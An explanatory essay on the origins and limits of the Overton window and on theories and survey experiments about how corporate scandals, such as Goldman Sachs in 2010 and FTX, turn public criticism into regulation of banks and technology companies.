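# The Overton Window and Public Criticism of Technology Companies: How the Range of Acceptable Regulation Changes

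## What the Overton window means and where the idea came from

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without expecting to lose office over them. The range changes over the years. It is named after Joseph Overton, an executive at a free-market think tank in Michigan, who worked out the idea in the mid-1990s as an aid to fundraising. Journalists and campaigners of all parties now use the term. Many critics of large technology companies hope to shift the window so that legislators can safely vote for rules on personal data, market power or artificial intelligence that they once avoided. Testing whether criticism has that effect requires a more exact concept than the metaphor.

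### What Overton left and what his colleagues added

Overton worked as an engineer at Dow Chemical before joining the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, in Midland, Michigan, in 1992. According to the center, prospective donors asked why they should fund a think tank, which has no vote in the legislature, instead of a candidate. Overton answered that politicians can pass only what is popular, or what they think is popular. A think tank that changes what the public will accept therefore changes what every politician can do, whoever wins the election.

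Overton wrote down very little of this. Joseph Lehman, his colleague and later the Center's president, recalled in an essay for the Mackinac Center (2023) that he still had Overton's longhand notes, in a folder labelled "Shifting Windows". The two men had planned a card brochure with a sliding window, found it too expensive to print, and made one prototype by hand. Lehman demonstrated the device for *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, an article on the Center's news site, Michigan Capitol Confidential. A sheet of yellow legal paper is numbered 0 to 100 down the side, and a slotted piece of plastic leaves only 30 to 60 visible. If the numbers are tax rates, a politician can propose 30 per cent but has no hope with 20 per cent until the window moves to show 20 to 50.

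Overton called this the "window of political possibilities". He died in a plane crash in June 2003, and his colleagues then named the idea after him. Almost everything in print about his theory was therefore written by other people. Lehman (2009) built a presentation around it and taught it to staff from other think tanks. Russell (2006), a graduate student in economics and former summer intern, wrote the Center's first essay on it for general readers.

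These accounts agree on the main points. Every possible policy on an issue can be arranged in a line, from the least government intervention to the most. Overton drew the line vertically, with "more free" at the top, so that nobody would confuse it with the left-right political spectrum. Only a range of neighbouring policies is politically possible at any time. Russell explained this limit with public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats politicians as self-interested like anyone else. They want to be re-elected, or at least to leave their party strong for a successor, so they stay within what their voters approve.

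Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, according to Russell, a politician there could back small changes in favour of homeschooling, but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. Two decades later, charter schools were well established. Proposing to restrict homeschooling had become politically dangerous, so the lower edge of the window had moved too.

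Lehman added that social change leads to political change, which in turn leads to policy change. He also defined the window more precisely in *‘The Overton Window’* (Lehman, 2010), writing that a policy lies inside it when officeholders "believe they can support the policies and survive the next election". By this definition, the window depends on politicians' beliefs about voters, which may be mistaken. Researchers have tested how accurately politicians judge public opinion.

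### The ladder of acceptability

The list of six steps that often appears with the window came from Joshua Treviño, a conservative writer, not from either man. Treviño suggested that an idea passes "roughly" through these stages: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. He learned of the window at one of the Center's training sessions and, according to Lehman, blogged about it from his hotel room that night. In May 2006, a writer at the left-wing site Daily Kos quoted the post at length.

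The window is a range on a scale that orders many policies, whereas the ladder shows how accepted a single policy is. Treviño offered no rule for telling one rung from the next. For Michigan in 2006, he rated homeschooling popular, tuition tax credits sensible and school vouchers acceptable, though he conceded that vouchers had recently been heavily defeated there.

Drink-driving shows how the ladder works. The Mackinac Center's executive vice president used it as his example of a shifted window in The Detroit News (2025). The historian Barron Lerner writes in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* that until the late 1970s, drunk drivers who had killed someone often pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour or a traffic violation, and the police would say that the victim had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. Firm punishment for drunk drivers was then close to "unthinkable". A 1968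 report attributed 25,000 deaths a year to alcohol on the roads, but it had little effect.

The radical stage might begin in 1978, when the journalist Doris Aiken founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers, or in 1980, when Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) after a driver with several earlier convictions killed her daughter. By 1982 the idea was at least acceptable. State legislators introduced almost four hundred bills that year, according to an April 1983 review in The New York Review of Books. By 1985 MADD had more than 300 chapters, so the idea seems to have become popular. It was becoming policy at the same time. Lerner counts over 700 new state laws by the middle of the decade. Among other things, they lowered the legal limit for alcohol in the blood, which had been as high as 0.15 per cent in some states, to 0.10 and then 0.08. In 1984 Congress also pushed the states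 towards a drinking age of 21 by threatening to withhold highway money.

In March 1939, however, a Gallup poll on road safety found that 95 per cent of Americans favoured taking away drunk drivers' licences and 90 per cent favoured jail. The policy was popular, in the ordinary sense, four decades before Lightner made her first speech, and a legislator who proposed it in 1939 would probably not have lost his seat. One poll cannot show that opinion held steady through the years between, but it casts doubt on the first rung of the ladder. It also exposes a gap in the theory, which describes what politicians can safely do but not which of those safe policies they will eventually enact.

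### Who moves it

According to Lehman, politicians mostly find out where the window is and stay inside it. He called the politician who shifts it alone a "rare and special case". In *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, a 2018 radio programme by On the Media, he compared lawmaking to the last five yards of a football field, where the legislature gets the glory for a play that others set up. He said lawmakers usually ratify what the public has already decided it wants.

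Most people who use the phrase today mean nearly the opposite. The same programme replayed the television host Rachel Maddow's explanation that people move the window by advocating "super-extreme positions" so that slightly less extreme ones seem moderate. The activist Sean McElwee said he did this deliberately with the demand to abolish the US immigration enforcement agency, and that once the demand became mainstream he would ask for something further left. He added that the tactic fails without people in the streets. The *Daily Kos* writer had drawn the same lesson in 2006, so the popular reading is nearly as old as the published theory.

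Lehman regards this as a misunderstanding. He told the programme that the window is a model of how ideas change, not a negotiating technique. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, distinguishes the two versions by how they are supposed to work. In the Center's version, advocates persuade people that an idea is good. In what he calls the "mutant" version, advocates put forward an idea to make another one look reasonable, and the idea need not be good or even sincerely meant. Yglesias thinks the first version is sound, if a little banal, and the second is unsupported. Some critics say the second is just an old bargaining tactic with a new name. Experiments on extreme proposals bear on whether that tactic works.

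If Lehman's account is right, critics who want stricter rules for a technology company should focus on persuading the public, and legislators will follow. The popular account suggests that a few prominent people with drastic demands may be enough.

Drink-driving fits neither account very well. Yanovitzky (2000), in *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*, analysed nearly 16,000 American news stories about it from 1978 to 1995. He found that the grassroots movement did much to put drink-driving in the news, but that policymakers had just as much influence on the coverage. Policymakers' actions in turn followed the solutions that the stories promoted, chiefly in periods when they were already making a lot of policy, so legislators were both leading and following. Much of the analysis rests on only eighteen yearly observations, too few to be confident about what caused what.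 In addition, a state legislator who raised the drinking age to keep federal highway funds was responding to Congress, regardless of what voters at home would tolerate.

### The trouble with testing it

Nobody observes the window directly. Lehman says in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that where exactly the edges lie is "a judgment call", and that the model makes what might otherwise seem a guess look slightly more precise. People tend to infer the window from the policies governments adopt. The Mackinac Center's explainer treats the United States' past ban on alcohol as a sign that Prohibition was then inside the window. Lehman's evidence that the Covid-19 pandemic "slammed" the window towards government control is mainly the closures, mask mandates and travel bans that governments imposed.

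Saying that a law passed because it was inside the Overton window is circular if the only evidence that it was inside is that it passed. Anyone could claim that the window had shifted after any change of policy, and no change of policy could prove them wrong.

Lehman's allowance for exceptional leaders makes the theory even harder to test. If a senator supports a bill well outside the supposed window, the theory predicts that she will lose her seat. But it can also explain her re-election, since she may be one of the rare leaders who can move the window alone, or the window may already have moved unnoticed. Her re-election counts against the theory only if somebody recorded the window's position beforehand, along with a way of recognising such leaders.

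In July 2010, Lehman wrote that the health care bill Congress had passed that year was outside the window, and that the November elections would show whether its supporters suffered "Overton's Revenge". Democrats lost the House, but a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. A fair test would therefore compare members who voted for the bill with similar members, in similar districts, who voted against it, and this comparison does not require the idea of a window.

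New America's *When Social Movements Write Policy* (2022) says the window is "not a law or supported by evidence from political science". This criticism applies to the popular version, which claims that pushing an idea far beyond what is politically possible brings a compromise closer. Lehman's version has a smaller problem. It is plausible that politicians avoid positions they expect would lose them their seats, but the theory gives no independent way to tell where the limit was last year and where it is now.

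### Four things to measure instead

Talk of a shifting window usually runs together several changes that researchers can measure one at a time.

| Component | What it is | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy preferences | What people want the government to do | Survey questions on specific proposals |
| Salience | How important an issue is to people, compared with other issues | Questions on the most important problem, or on what would decide a vote |
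| Perceived norms | What people believe most others think or accept, rightly or wrongly | Asking people to estimate others' answers, then comparing with the real ones |
| Politicians' behaviour | What politicians propose or vote for | Bills, amendments, roll-call votes, party platforms |

The four often move together, so a single metaphor can seem to cover them, but any of them can move alone. In the drink-driving case, preferences were already lopsided in 1939. The *New York Review* article of 1983 noted that Americans told pollsters they wanted harsher punishment, while juries often ignored the law and people still saw the drunk driver as a friend or neighbour. After 1980, the most visible changes were in the attention the subject received and then in the number of bills. A researcher who tracked only preferences would have had little warning of the 700 laws.

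A legislature can change a law even when public opinion stays the same. Michigan had a right-to-work law, which barred contracts that oblige employees to pay a union, and the Mackinac Center regarded it as one of its great successes in shifting the window. A new Democratic majority repealed it in 2023. Lehman told a Mackinac Center podcast that polls still showed people disliked compulsory support for unions, and he bet that some of the lawmakers were "sweating" about the next election. If he read the polls correctly, the repeal came from a change in who held the seats rather than a change in public opinion.

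Perceived norms can also change on their own. Suppose seven in ten voters want a limit on what companies may do with location data, but most legislators believe only three in ten do. A newspaper then publishes a reliable poll. No voter has changed her mind, and voters may care about the issue no more than before, but a legislator who reads the poll now has less reason to fear proposing the limit.

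## Theories of how criticism of a company reaches policy

Political scientists and sociologists have two main explanations for why a policy that looked impossible one year can pass the next. Theories of attention are based on the fact that most people ignore most of what governments do. A company with good lobbyists can therefore usually get the rules it wants, until something makes the issue salient to the public. Theories of perceived norms are based on the fact that people often keep quiet about views they think are unpopular, so an opinion that many share can seem rare until enough of them voice it.

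### Widening the fight

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that the outcome of a political conflict depends on who takes part in it. In his example, a quarrel between Tom and Dick changes once Harry joins in, no matter what Harry does. Whoever expects to win therefore has a reason to keep others out, while whoever expects to lose has a reason to bring them in. He thought the most effective tactic was to keep a dispute out of the public domain altogether, because public authorities then have no part in settling it.

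A user who dislikes what a social network does with her data has almost no leverage, because she can only accept the terms or leave. If a newspaper prints her complaint and a legislator takes it up, the network faces an opponent that can fine it. This changes the balance of power even if nobody thinks worse of the company.

Schattschneider also argued that the greatest danger to a cause is a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws away its audience, rather than a direct attack by its opponents. An election or a war may therefore relieve a company of public criticism.

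He offered this as a way of looking at politics, and conceded that a point of view "is not something that can be proved". The remark about Harry is hard to refute, since any change in the quarrel would confirm it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the idea testable in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. He argued that organised business usually gets its way on issues that few voters follow. Legislators and many reporters defer to managers' expertise on such issues. Once voters care, a politician can gain by defying business, and lobbying is less effective.

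Culpepper's claim would be wrong if companies won as often on front-page issues as on obscure ones. This comparison is hard to make because companies presumably try hardest to avoid publicity on issues they expect to lose. The theory also implies that large majority support for a rule has little effect as long as hardly anyone votes on the basis of it. That would help explain why the 1939 majority for jailing drunk drivers had so little effect.

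Politicians may also act before the public takes an interest in an issue, because they fear that it will. V. O. Key, an American political scientist, wrote in 1961 that latent opinion is almost the only kind that makes those in government anxious. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, quote him to explain that scandals matter because officials cannot be sure whether an inattentive public will stay inattentive. Taeku Lee of Harvard told Grossmann (2026), in the podcast *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that polls show the tip of an iceberg and latent opinion is the part under water.

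Anyone can attribute a reform's success or failure to the strength of latent opinion after the fact. Culpepper told Grossmann that a scandal about ExxonMobil's early knowledge of climate change had little effect in the United States partly because Americans had built up less latent anger at oil companies than Europeans had. That explanation can be tested only if someone measures the anger before the scandal breaks. Otherwise it is circular, like inferring the Overton window from the laws that pass.

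### Policy windows and the events that open them

Making a law takes more than attention. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains the rest of the process with three "streams", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call problems, policies and politics. The problem stream consists of conditions that people think government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), includes elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. The streams run separately most of the time, but when they meet, a "policy window" opens briefly and a proposal can get onto the government's agenda.

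Kingdon's policy window is a period of time, whereas the Overton window is a range of policies. A bill can stay well within the Overton window for decades without a policy window opening for it.

Someone also has to join the streams. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). Culpepper, who has studied several policy entrepreneurs who took on large companies, told Grossmann that they are all tenacious, since they lose many battles before they win one.

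If Kingdon is right, laws that follow a scandal should consist mostly of proposals that were already in circulation, and a scandal without an existing proposal should produce little legislation. Researchers could check this by comparing new laws with earlier bills, but few do anything that strict. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, observes that Kingdon's concepts are flexible enough to fit most contexts, which makes them popular but is also their weakness. Once a law has passed, researchers can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity that came together.

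Kingdon also introduced the term "focusing event", which he used loosely to cover crises and disasters, symbols that catch on, and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, narrowed the definition. The event must be sudden and fairly uncommon, and it must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm later. The harm must fall mainly on one place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at the same time. An oil spill meets all of these conditions.

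Most corporate scandals fail at least one of the conditions for a focusing event, because executives know what the company did long before anyone else and the victims may live anywhere. Culpepper and colleagues therefore drop the requirements that everyone learn of the event at the same time and that the harm be concentrated in one place. They point out that Goldman Sachs knew the mortgage market was falling well before the public did, and that the crash of 2008 was still a focusing event for financial regulation. In their definition, a focusing event concentrates public attention on a particular occurrence, and elites have trouble controlling how the media present it.

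The wider definition of a focusing event includes attention, so it excludes events that were ignored and makes it true by definition that focusing events attract attention. With Birkland's criteria, an observer can recognise an oil spill as a focusing event without knowing whether anybody paid attention to it, and can therefore discover that some spills change nothing. The word "scandal" raises the same problem, because Culpepper and colleagues require a transgression, its public revelation, and intense, disapproving coverage. Their claims about what happens after the coverage can still be tested, but their theory cannot explain why one company's misconduct becomes a scandal and another's goes unnoticed, and they acknowledge that they do not try to explain this.

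Following the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson, they distinguish hard issues from easy ones, on which people have a gut reaction or know what their party thinks. They predict that scandals will change minds on hard issues, such as banking or data protection, because voters have few settled opinions about them. They also expect corporate scandals to unite the parties more than political scandals do, since most people do not think of a bank or a search engine as belonging to either side.

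### Long calm, sudden change, fading interest

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones try to explain both why policy stays the same for so long and why it suddenly changes. In most policy areas, most of the time, a push in one direction provokes a push back, so policy stays near where it was. Often a small community of officials, experts and companies runs the area undisturbed, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Such a monopoly depends on a favourable image, meaning the accepted way of thinking about the subject, and on a venue, meaning the institution with authority to decide.

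Critics can try to change a company's image or take their complaint to a new venue. They might, for example, persuade people to see a free email service as a surveillance business. Baumgartner and Jones illustrate a change of venue with American tobacco, where most of the action came from legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general. Other states copied him, and the eventual settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

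When a policy monopoly breaks down, one change can lead to more. People can attend to only a few aspects of a complicated question at a time, so when their attention jumps, say from a service's convenience to its effect on children, they may reverse their position even though they still find it just as convenient. Politicians also imitate each other, and when they talk about an issue because the public seems worried, the public worries more.

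This account, known as punctuated equilibrium, predicts many tiny policy changes, a few very large ones, and not much in between. It would be wrong if policy usually moved in moderate steps as problems got worse. Baumgartner and Jones have tested their ideas on long runs of data, including the coverage of American nuclear power. The theory is much less useful for predicting when a particular policy monopoly will break, because small and seemingly random events can set off the spiral.

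The thermostat effect may also work against critics who have just won. Baumgartner and Jones cite research by Christopher Wlezien suggesting that when policy becomes more liberal than the public wants, opinion turns more conservative, and vice versa. A strict new law on technology companies might then reduce the demand for another one, so each victory may not move the Overton window further in the same direction.

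In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public attention to a problem rises and then fades. At first, the problem worries experts and hardly anyone else. Some event then alarms the public, and people are eager to solve the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Interest declines and another issue takes its place, though the original problem may be no smaller than before.

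If Downs is right, reformers have to legislate early, and a company can gain a lot by waiting. An issue that held the public's attention for many years without new events to renew it would be evidence against his theory. He also thought that agencies and programmes set up at the peak of attention usually outlast it, and that a problem that has been through the cycle tends to get more attention afterwards than one that never has.

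### Goldman Sachs before the Senate

In April 2010, despite the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, a bill to regulate American banks was stuck in the Senate. Republicans were filibustering what became the Dodd-Frank Act, using a rule that lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills, in the hope of winning concessions that would weaken it. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*, describes how Culpepper and Lee think the deadlock ended.

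Carl Levin, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which can compel companies to produce documents. Culpepper told Grossmann that Goldman Sachs handed over about two million emails, assuming nobody would get through them. Levin's staff got through them and found employees calling Timberwolf, a package of risky mortgage debt, a "shitty deal". The bank expected the market to fall, so it had been getting similar debt off its own books while selling such packages to its clients.

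On 27 April Levin and his colleagues questioned Goldman executives for eleven hours. When Levin asked David Viniar, the chief financial officer, how he felt when he read his employees' remarks, Viniar answered, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email." The filibuster ended almost overnight, and Dodd-Frank became law within three months. Culpepper added that the bill became tougher on proprietary trading, in which banks bet with their own money.

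Culpepper and Lee argue that the bill became politically harder to oppose because Republicans did not want to appear on television defending Goldman Sachs. In their account, no member of Congress changed their mind about the bill's merits. By Lehman's definition, the Overton window had moved in a matter of days.

The attention theories fit the episode well. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had been obvious since 2008 and the proposal was already before the Senate, so the hearing supplied the politics, which had been missing. In Schattschneider's terms, Levin brought in an audience that had been unable to follow the argument. Most people can judge a salesman who privately despises what he sells, even if a conflict of interest in mortgage-backed debt is hard to understand. Culpepper and Lee's *The Art of the Shitty Deal* describes how the hearings gave the media a clear story line and made Goldman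 and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, the face of finance.

It is less certain whether the hearing caused the collapse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had sued Goldman for fraud eleven days earlier, so the bank was already in disgrace. The Democratic leadership was forcing one vote after another to make the Republicans' obstruction visible. The Republicans' chief negotiator, Richard Shelby, said he had received assurances about future bailouts. The Republicans had also been blocking only the start of debate, and most of them later voted against the bill. Levin's hearing may have been decisive, or it may have brought the collapse forward by a week or two.

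It is also an odd example of public criticism forcing politicians to act, because a politician, Levin, organised the criticism using his subpoena power, and newspapers reported it. As with drink-driving, lawmakers were both leading public opinion and responding to it.

In May 2018 Congress loosened the law by raising the threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Culpepper noted that the change relieved Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, of some requirements. He thinks such retreats are normal because governments overadjust after a scandal and companies then gradually weaken the rules.

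Most of the Act survived in 2018, as Downs would have expected of a law created at a peak of attention. But a theory that allows for both survival and erosion is compatible with nearly any outcome unless it specifies which parts should go first. According to the theory of quiet politics, companies should win back the technical provisions that few voters have heard of, such as the threshold for bank supervision. A repeal of the law's most popular protections at the height of public interest in banking would have been much stronger evidence against that theory.

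### When people hide what they think

The senators in April 2010 apparently changed their behaviour but not their opinions. Theories of norms describe a related situation in which people already hold an opinion but do not dare to express it.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one wants because of the consequences of admitting it. If most people who want something stay silent, each concludes from the others' silence that few people agree with her. A central example in the book is Eastern Europe in 1989, where governments that had seemed secure fell within months, surprising even many who had opposed them. A milder version could occur in a legislature if many members wanted to break up a large technology company but stayed silent because each thought the others would consider the idea eccentric.

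Kuran's theory applies only when people's private opinions differ from those they express in public. If people give the same answers anonymously as they do in front of their colleagues, they are not hiding opinions that a shock could lead them to express.

How quickly such a silence breaks depends on people's thresholds, which Granovetter (1978) defined in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* as the number of others who must act before a person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 60 waits for 60 others. The threshold reflects everything that affects the person's decision, including how much she wants to act and how much she fears the consequences.

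Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until everyone is rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window. But two people are now waiting to see two rioters, and there is only one, so nobody joins him.

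| Round | Rioters with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Rioters with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the other.

The general rule is short. Let *r(t)* be the share of people acting at time *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

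*r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*,

and the process stops when *F(r) = r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached is already acting. The sensitivity is not peculiar to neat rows of numbers. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

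Chance also affects how many people riot, even when crowds come from the same city. Suppose that crowds of 100 gather at random from a city where thresholds are evenly spread. In 37 per cent of crowds nobody has threshold 0, so nobody riots. In another 14 per cent one person has threshold 0 but nobody has threshold 1, so that person riots alone. More than half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter.

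Applied to legislators deciding whether to sponsor a bill, rather than rioters deciding whether to break a window, the model implies that two parliaments with almost identical opinions could treat the same proposal in opposite ways. One might pass it within a year while the other left it with a single sponsor. An observer who inferred each parliament's opinions from the result would badly misjudge at least one of them.

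Granovetter wrote that his model would in effect be false if nearly everyone's threshold were 0 or 100 per cent, because people would then not be responding to each other. Legislators who all denounce a company on the same morning may be responding to the same headline, just as pedestrians who open umbrellas together are mostly responding to the rain.

Measuring thresholds in advance is much harder. David Dozier tried it in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's circumstances, then predicted the outcome in the other five. The threshold model predicted better than ordinary statistical methods only when those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. Even then, Granovetter advised caution, because some of the information could not have been collected beforehand.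 Cascade models have been easier to apply to events that have already happened. Slee (2012) writes in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that they were prominent in the debate over the Arab Spring.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, two scholars of international relations, applied similar reasoning to governments in 1998. Campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a new norm. Once enough have adopted it, others follow in a "norm cascade", largely to protect their reputations, and eventually the norm seems too obvious to discuss. They suggested that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have joined. Around 60 governments supported the campaign against land mines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the mine-ban treaty that December.

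Their account would be wrong if, after the supposed tipping point, states still adopted a rule only where local campaigners demanded it. The figure of one third is less reliable than the general idea, because the tipping point in Granovetter's model depends entirely on how thresholds are distributed. In his crowd of 100, it depended on a single person. Experimenters have since looked for tipping points in small groups.

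### From revelation to law

A scandal can provide what both sets of theories require. It attracts attention and creates what Lee calls common knowledge, meaning that people learn what the company did and that everybody else has heard about it too. Together, the theories imply a sequence that runs from revelation to coverage, then to anger, to stronger preferences and greater salience, to a response from politicians, and finally to a law, though it can fail at any step.

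| Link | How it can break |
|---|---|
| Revelation to coverage | Other news crowds it out, or editors doubt that it will shock anyone |
| Coverage to anger | Rival outlets tell different stories, or readers have already taken sides |
| Anger to preference and salience | People blame one villain and want no new rule, or want a rule but do not care much about it |
| Preference and salience to politicians' response | Politicians misjudge voters, or expect them to forget before the election |
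| Politicians' response to law | Nobody has a proposal ready, opponents block it, or lobbyists amend it until little remains |

Survey experiments have tested how news coverage of a scandal affects public opinion. Culpepper and colleagues report that reading about a scandal raises anger, support for regulation and the salience of the issue. It is harder to study what leads newspapers to cover a scandal and whether public opinion then changes policy, because experimenters cannot control what newspapers publish or whether legislatures pass a bill.

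The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 shows that a scandal can fail to build support for regulation even when it seems likely to. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had misused customers' money, and large majorities of voters in both parties thought he was guilty. Cryptocurrency is also hard for the public to understand, and Culpepper told Grossmann that more than 70 per cent of respondents admitted to knowing little about it. Yet only 14 per cent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 31 per cent of Democrats, according to Prospect. Left-leaning outlets had described the collapse as a failure of regulation, while right-leaning outlets had focused on a dishonest man who gave money to Democrats.

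According to the hard-issue theory, the FTX scandal should have united people behind new rules. Culpepper and Lee explain why it didn't by adding the condition that the media must tell a single story. This is plausible, but they added the condition after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested on a new scandal. It also gives critics of technology companies less reason for hope. Prospect points out that the most compelling successes in the book are at least ten years old, and that media audiences have become more divided since.

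Even if each of the five links held 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about one revelation in six would end in a law. The links are probably not independent, since an outrage big enough to dominate the news is also more likely to frighten politicians, and nobody knows the true percentages. But Lee himself told Grossmann that if researchers pooled every scandal, the average effect might not be very big. He and Culpepper chose to study how reform becomes possible rather than how often it happens.

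## Experiments on news of corporate wrongdoing

People who read a lot about a corporate scandal usually follow politics more closely than people who ignore it, and some already disliked the company. If they also want stricter rules, the news may not be the reason. Experimenters therefore choose at random who reads about the scandal and who reads something dull. The two groups are then alike on average in everything except the article, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the article probably caused the difference.

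Culpepper, Lee and a few co-authors have run most of the main experiments on news of corporate wrongdoing. The experiments test how news coverage affects public opinion, which is one part of the sequence from revelation to law.

### Bank scandals in six countries

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee report on a survey of 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. This first wave collected only background information. Between February and May, 17,474 of them returned for an experiment in which each read one mock news article.

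Most of the articles described a real scandal at a large bank in the reader's own country, in language taken from real coverage. Americans read about Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers, Germans about Deutsche Bank, and Britons about Lloyds. The control group read ordinary business news about a non-bank company, such as the office-supplies chain Office Depot. All participants then said whether they agreed with six statements, such as that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail, or that government should not regulate bankers' bonuses. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the strongest support for regulation.

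| Article | What it contained | Effect on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scandal | What the bank did | 0.10 |
| Left party | The scandal, with comments from a party of the left | 0.10 |
| Right party | The scandal, with comments from a party of the right | 0.13 |
| Capture | The scandal, with an account of banks' hold over their regulators | 0.12 |
| Victim | The scandal, told through one victim's experience | 0.11 |
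| Positive | Praise for the bank's chief executive and a policy message that suited banks | Not significant |

The five scandal articles all raised support for regulation, by amounts too close to tell apart. This surprised Lee, who told Grossmann that he had once worked as an organiser for "lost political causes" and had a strong hunch that stories about individual victims would work much better than a plain account of what a company did. He thought campaigners often share that hunch, but the experiments do not support it.

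Comments from politicians did not weaken the effect either. But in every country except Switzerland, the left-wing and right-wing articles ended with nearly the same policy position. Readers there did not have to choose between their party and stricter rules, so the result is weak evidence about scandals on which the parties disagree.

The favourable article, the closest thing in the experiment to a company's public relations, did not lower support for regulation. But the researchers tested only one such article in each country, so the result does not show that good publicity never helps a bank.

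Between August and October 2020, Culpepper and colleagues ran a follow-up with a different bank and a different scandal in each country, using only the capture version. About 7,400 people took part in the comparison. Support for regulation rose again, but by only 0.06.

Results for individual countries were less consistent. In the first experiment, the scandal articles, taken together, had a significant effect in Australia, France, Germany and the United States. In the follow-up, the effect was significant in Australia, France and the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the lack of a significant effect in Germany to the article they used there, and in the United States to the heated mood before the presidential election. The American article in the follow-up, about misconduct by Goldman Sachs, had no detectable effect on what Americans wanted from regulators, although the bank's humiliation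 before the Senate ten years earlier supposedly helped pass the Dodd-Frank Act.

Switzerland was the only country without a significant effect in either experiment. Swiss respondents trusted big banks more, averaging 4.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.9 to 3.6 in the other five countries, where the most common answer was the lowest one available. Culpepper and colleagues suggest that Switzerland had less latent opinion against banks for a scandal to bring out. This is a reasonable guess, but they made no prediction about differences between countries before seeing the data. In the first experiment, the Swiss effect was also in the same direction as the others and did not differ significantly from those in the countries where the effect was significant.

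### How much is 0.12?

An average rise of 0.12 on the five-point bank scale could reflect large shifts by a few readers or small shifts by many. The scale combines six questions. If they count equally, the average would rise by 0.12 if 12 readers in every 100 moved one step toward regulation on all six questions and the other 88 did not change. It would rise by the same amount if 20 moved up that far and 8 moved down equally far, or if about 72 moved up one step on a single question.

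The effects in the first bank experiment were 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread. If opinions follow a bell curve and half the public supports a bill, an effect of 15 per cent of a standard deviation would raise support to 56 per cent, provided that everyone read the article. The smaller effect in the follow-up would raise it from 50 to about 53 per cent.

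Such a shift could decide a close referendum, but it would make little difference to a proposal that four fifths of voters already supported and that legislators were ignoring for other reasons. Culpepper and colleagues also report that people who trusted banks one point less on the nine-point scale scored 0.16 higher on support for regulation. Reading about a scandal therefore raised support by slightly less than the difference associated with one point of trust.

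A real scandal produces hundreds of articles, so it may well shift people's views more than a single article can. But the total effect can't be calculated by multiplying the effect of one article by the number of articles, because later articles mostly repeat earlier ones. Multiplying would imply that, at 0.12 points per article, anyone who started in the middle of the scale would reach the top after 17 articles.

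### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2018, news organisations revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used a Facebook app to get private information on as many as 87 million people. California and the European Union passed new rules for technology companies in the following years. In March 2023, Culpepper and colleagues tested whether the story could still change minds. First, 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States answered a background survey. Ten days later, the researchers invited them back and gave them an article about either the scandal or an ordinary retailer.

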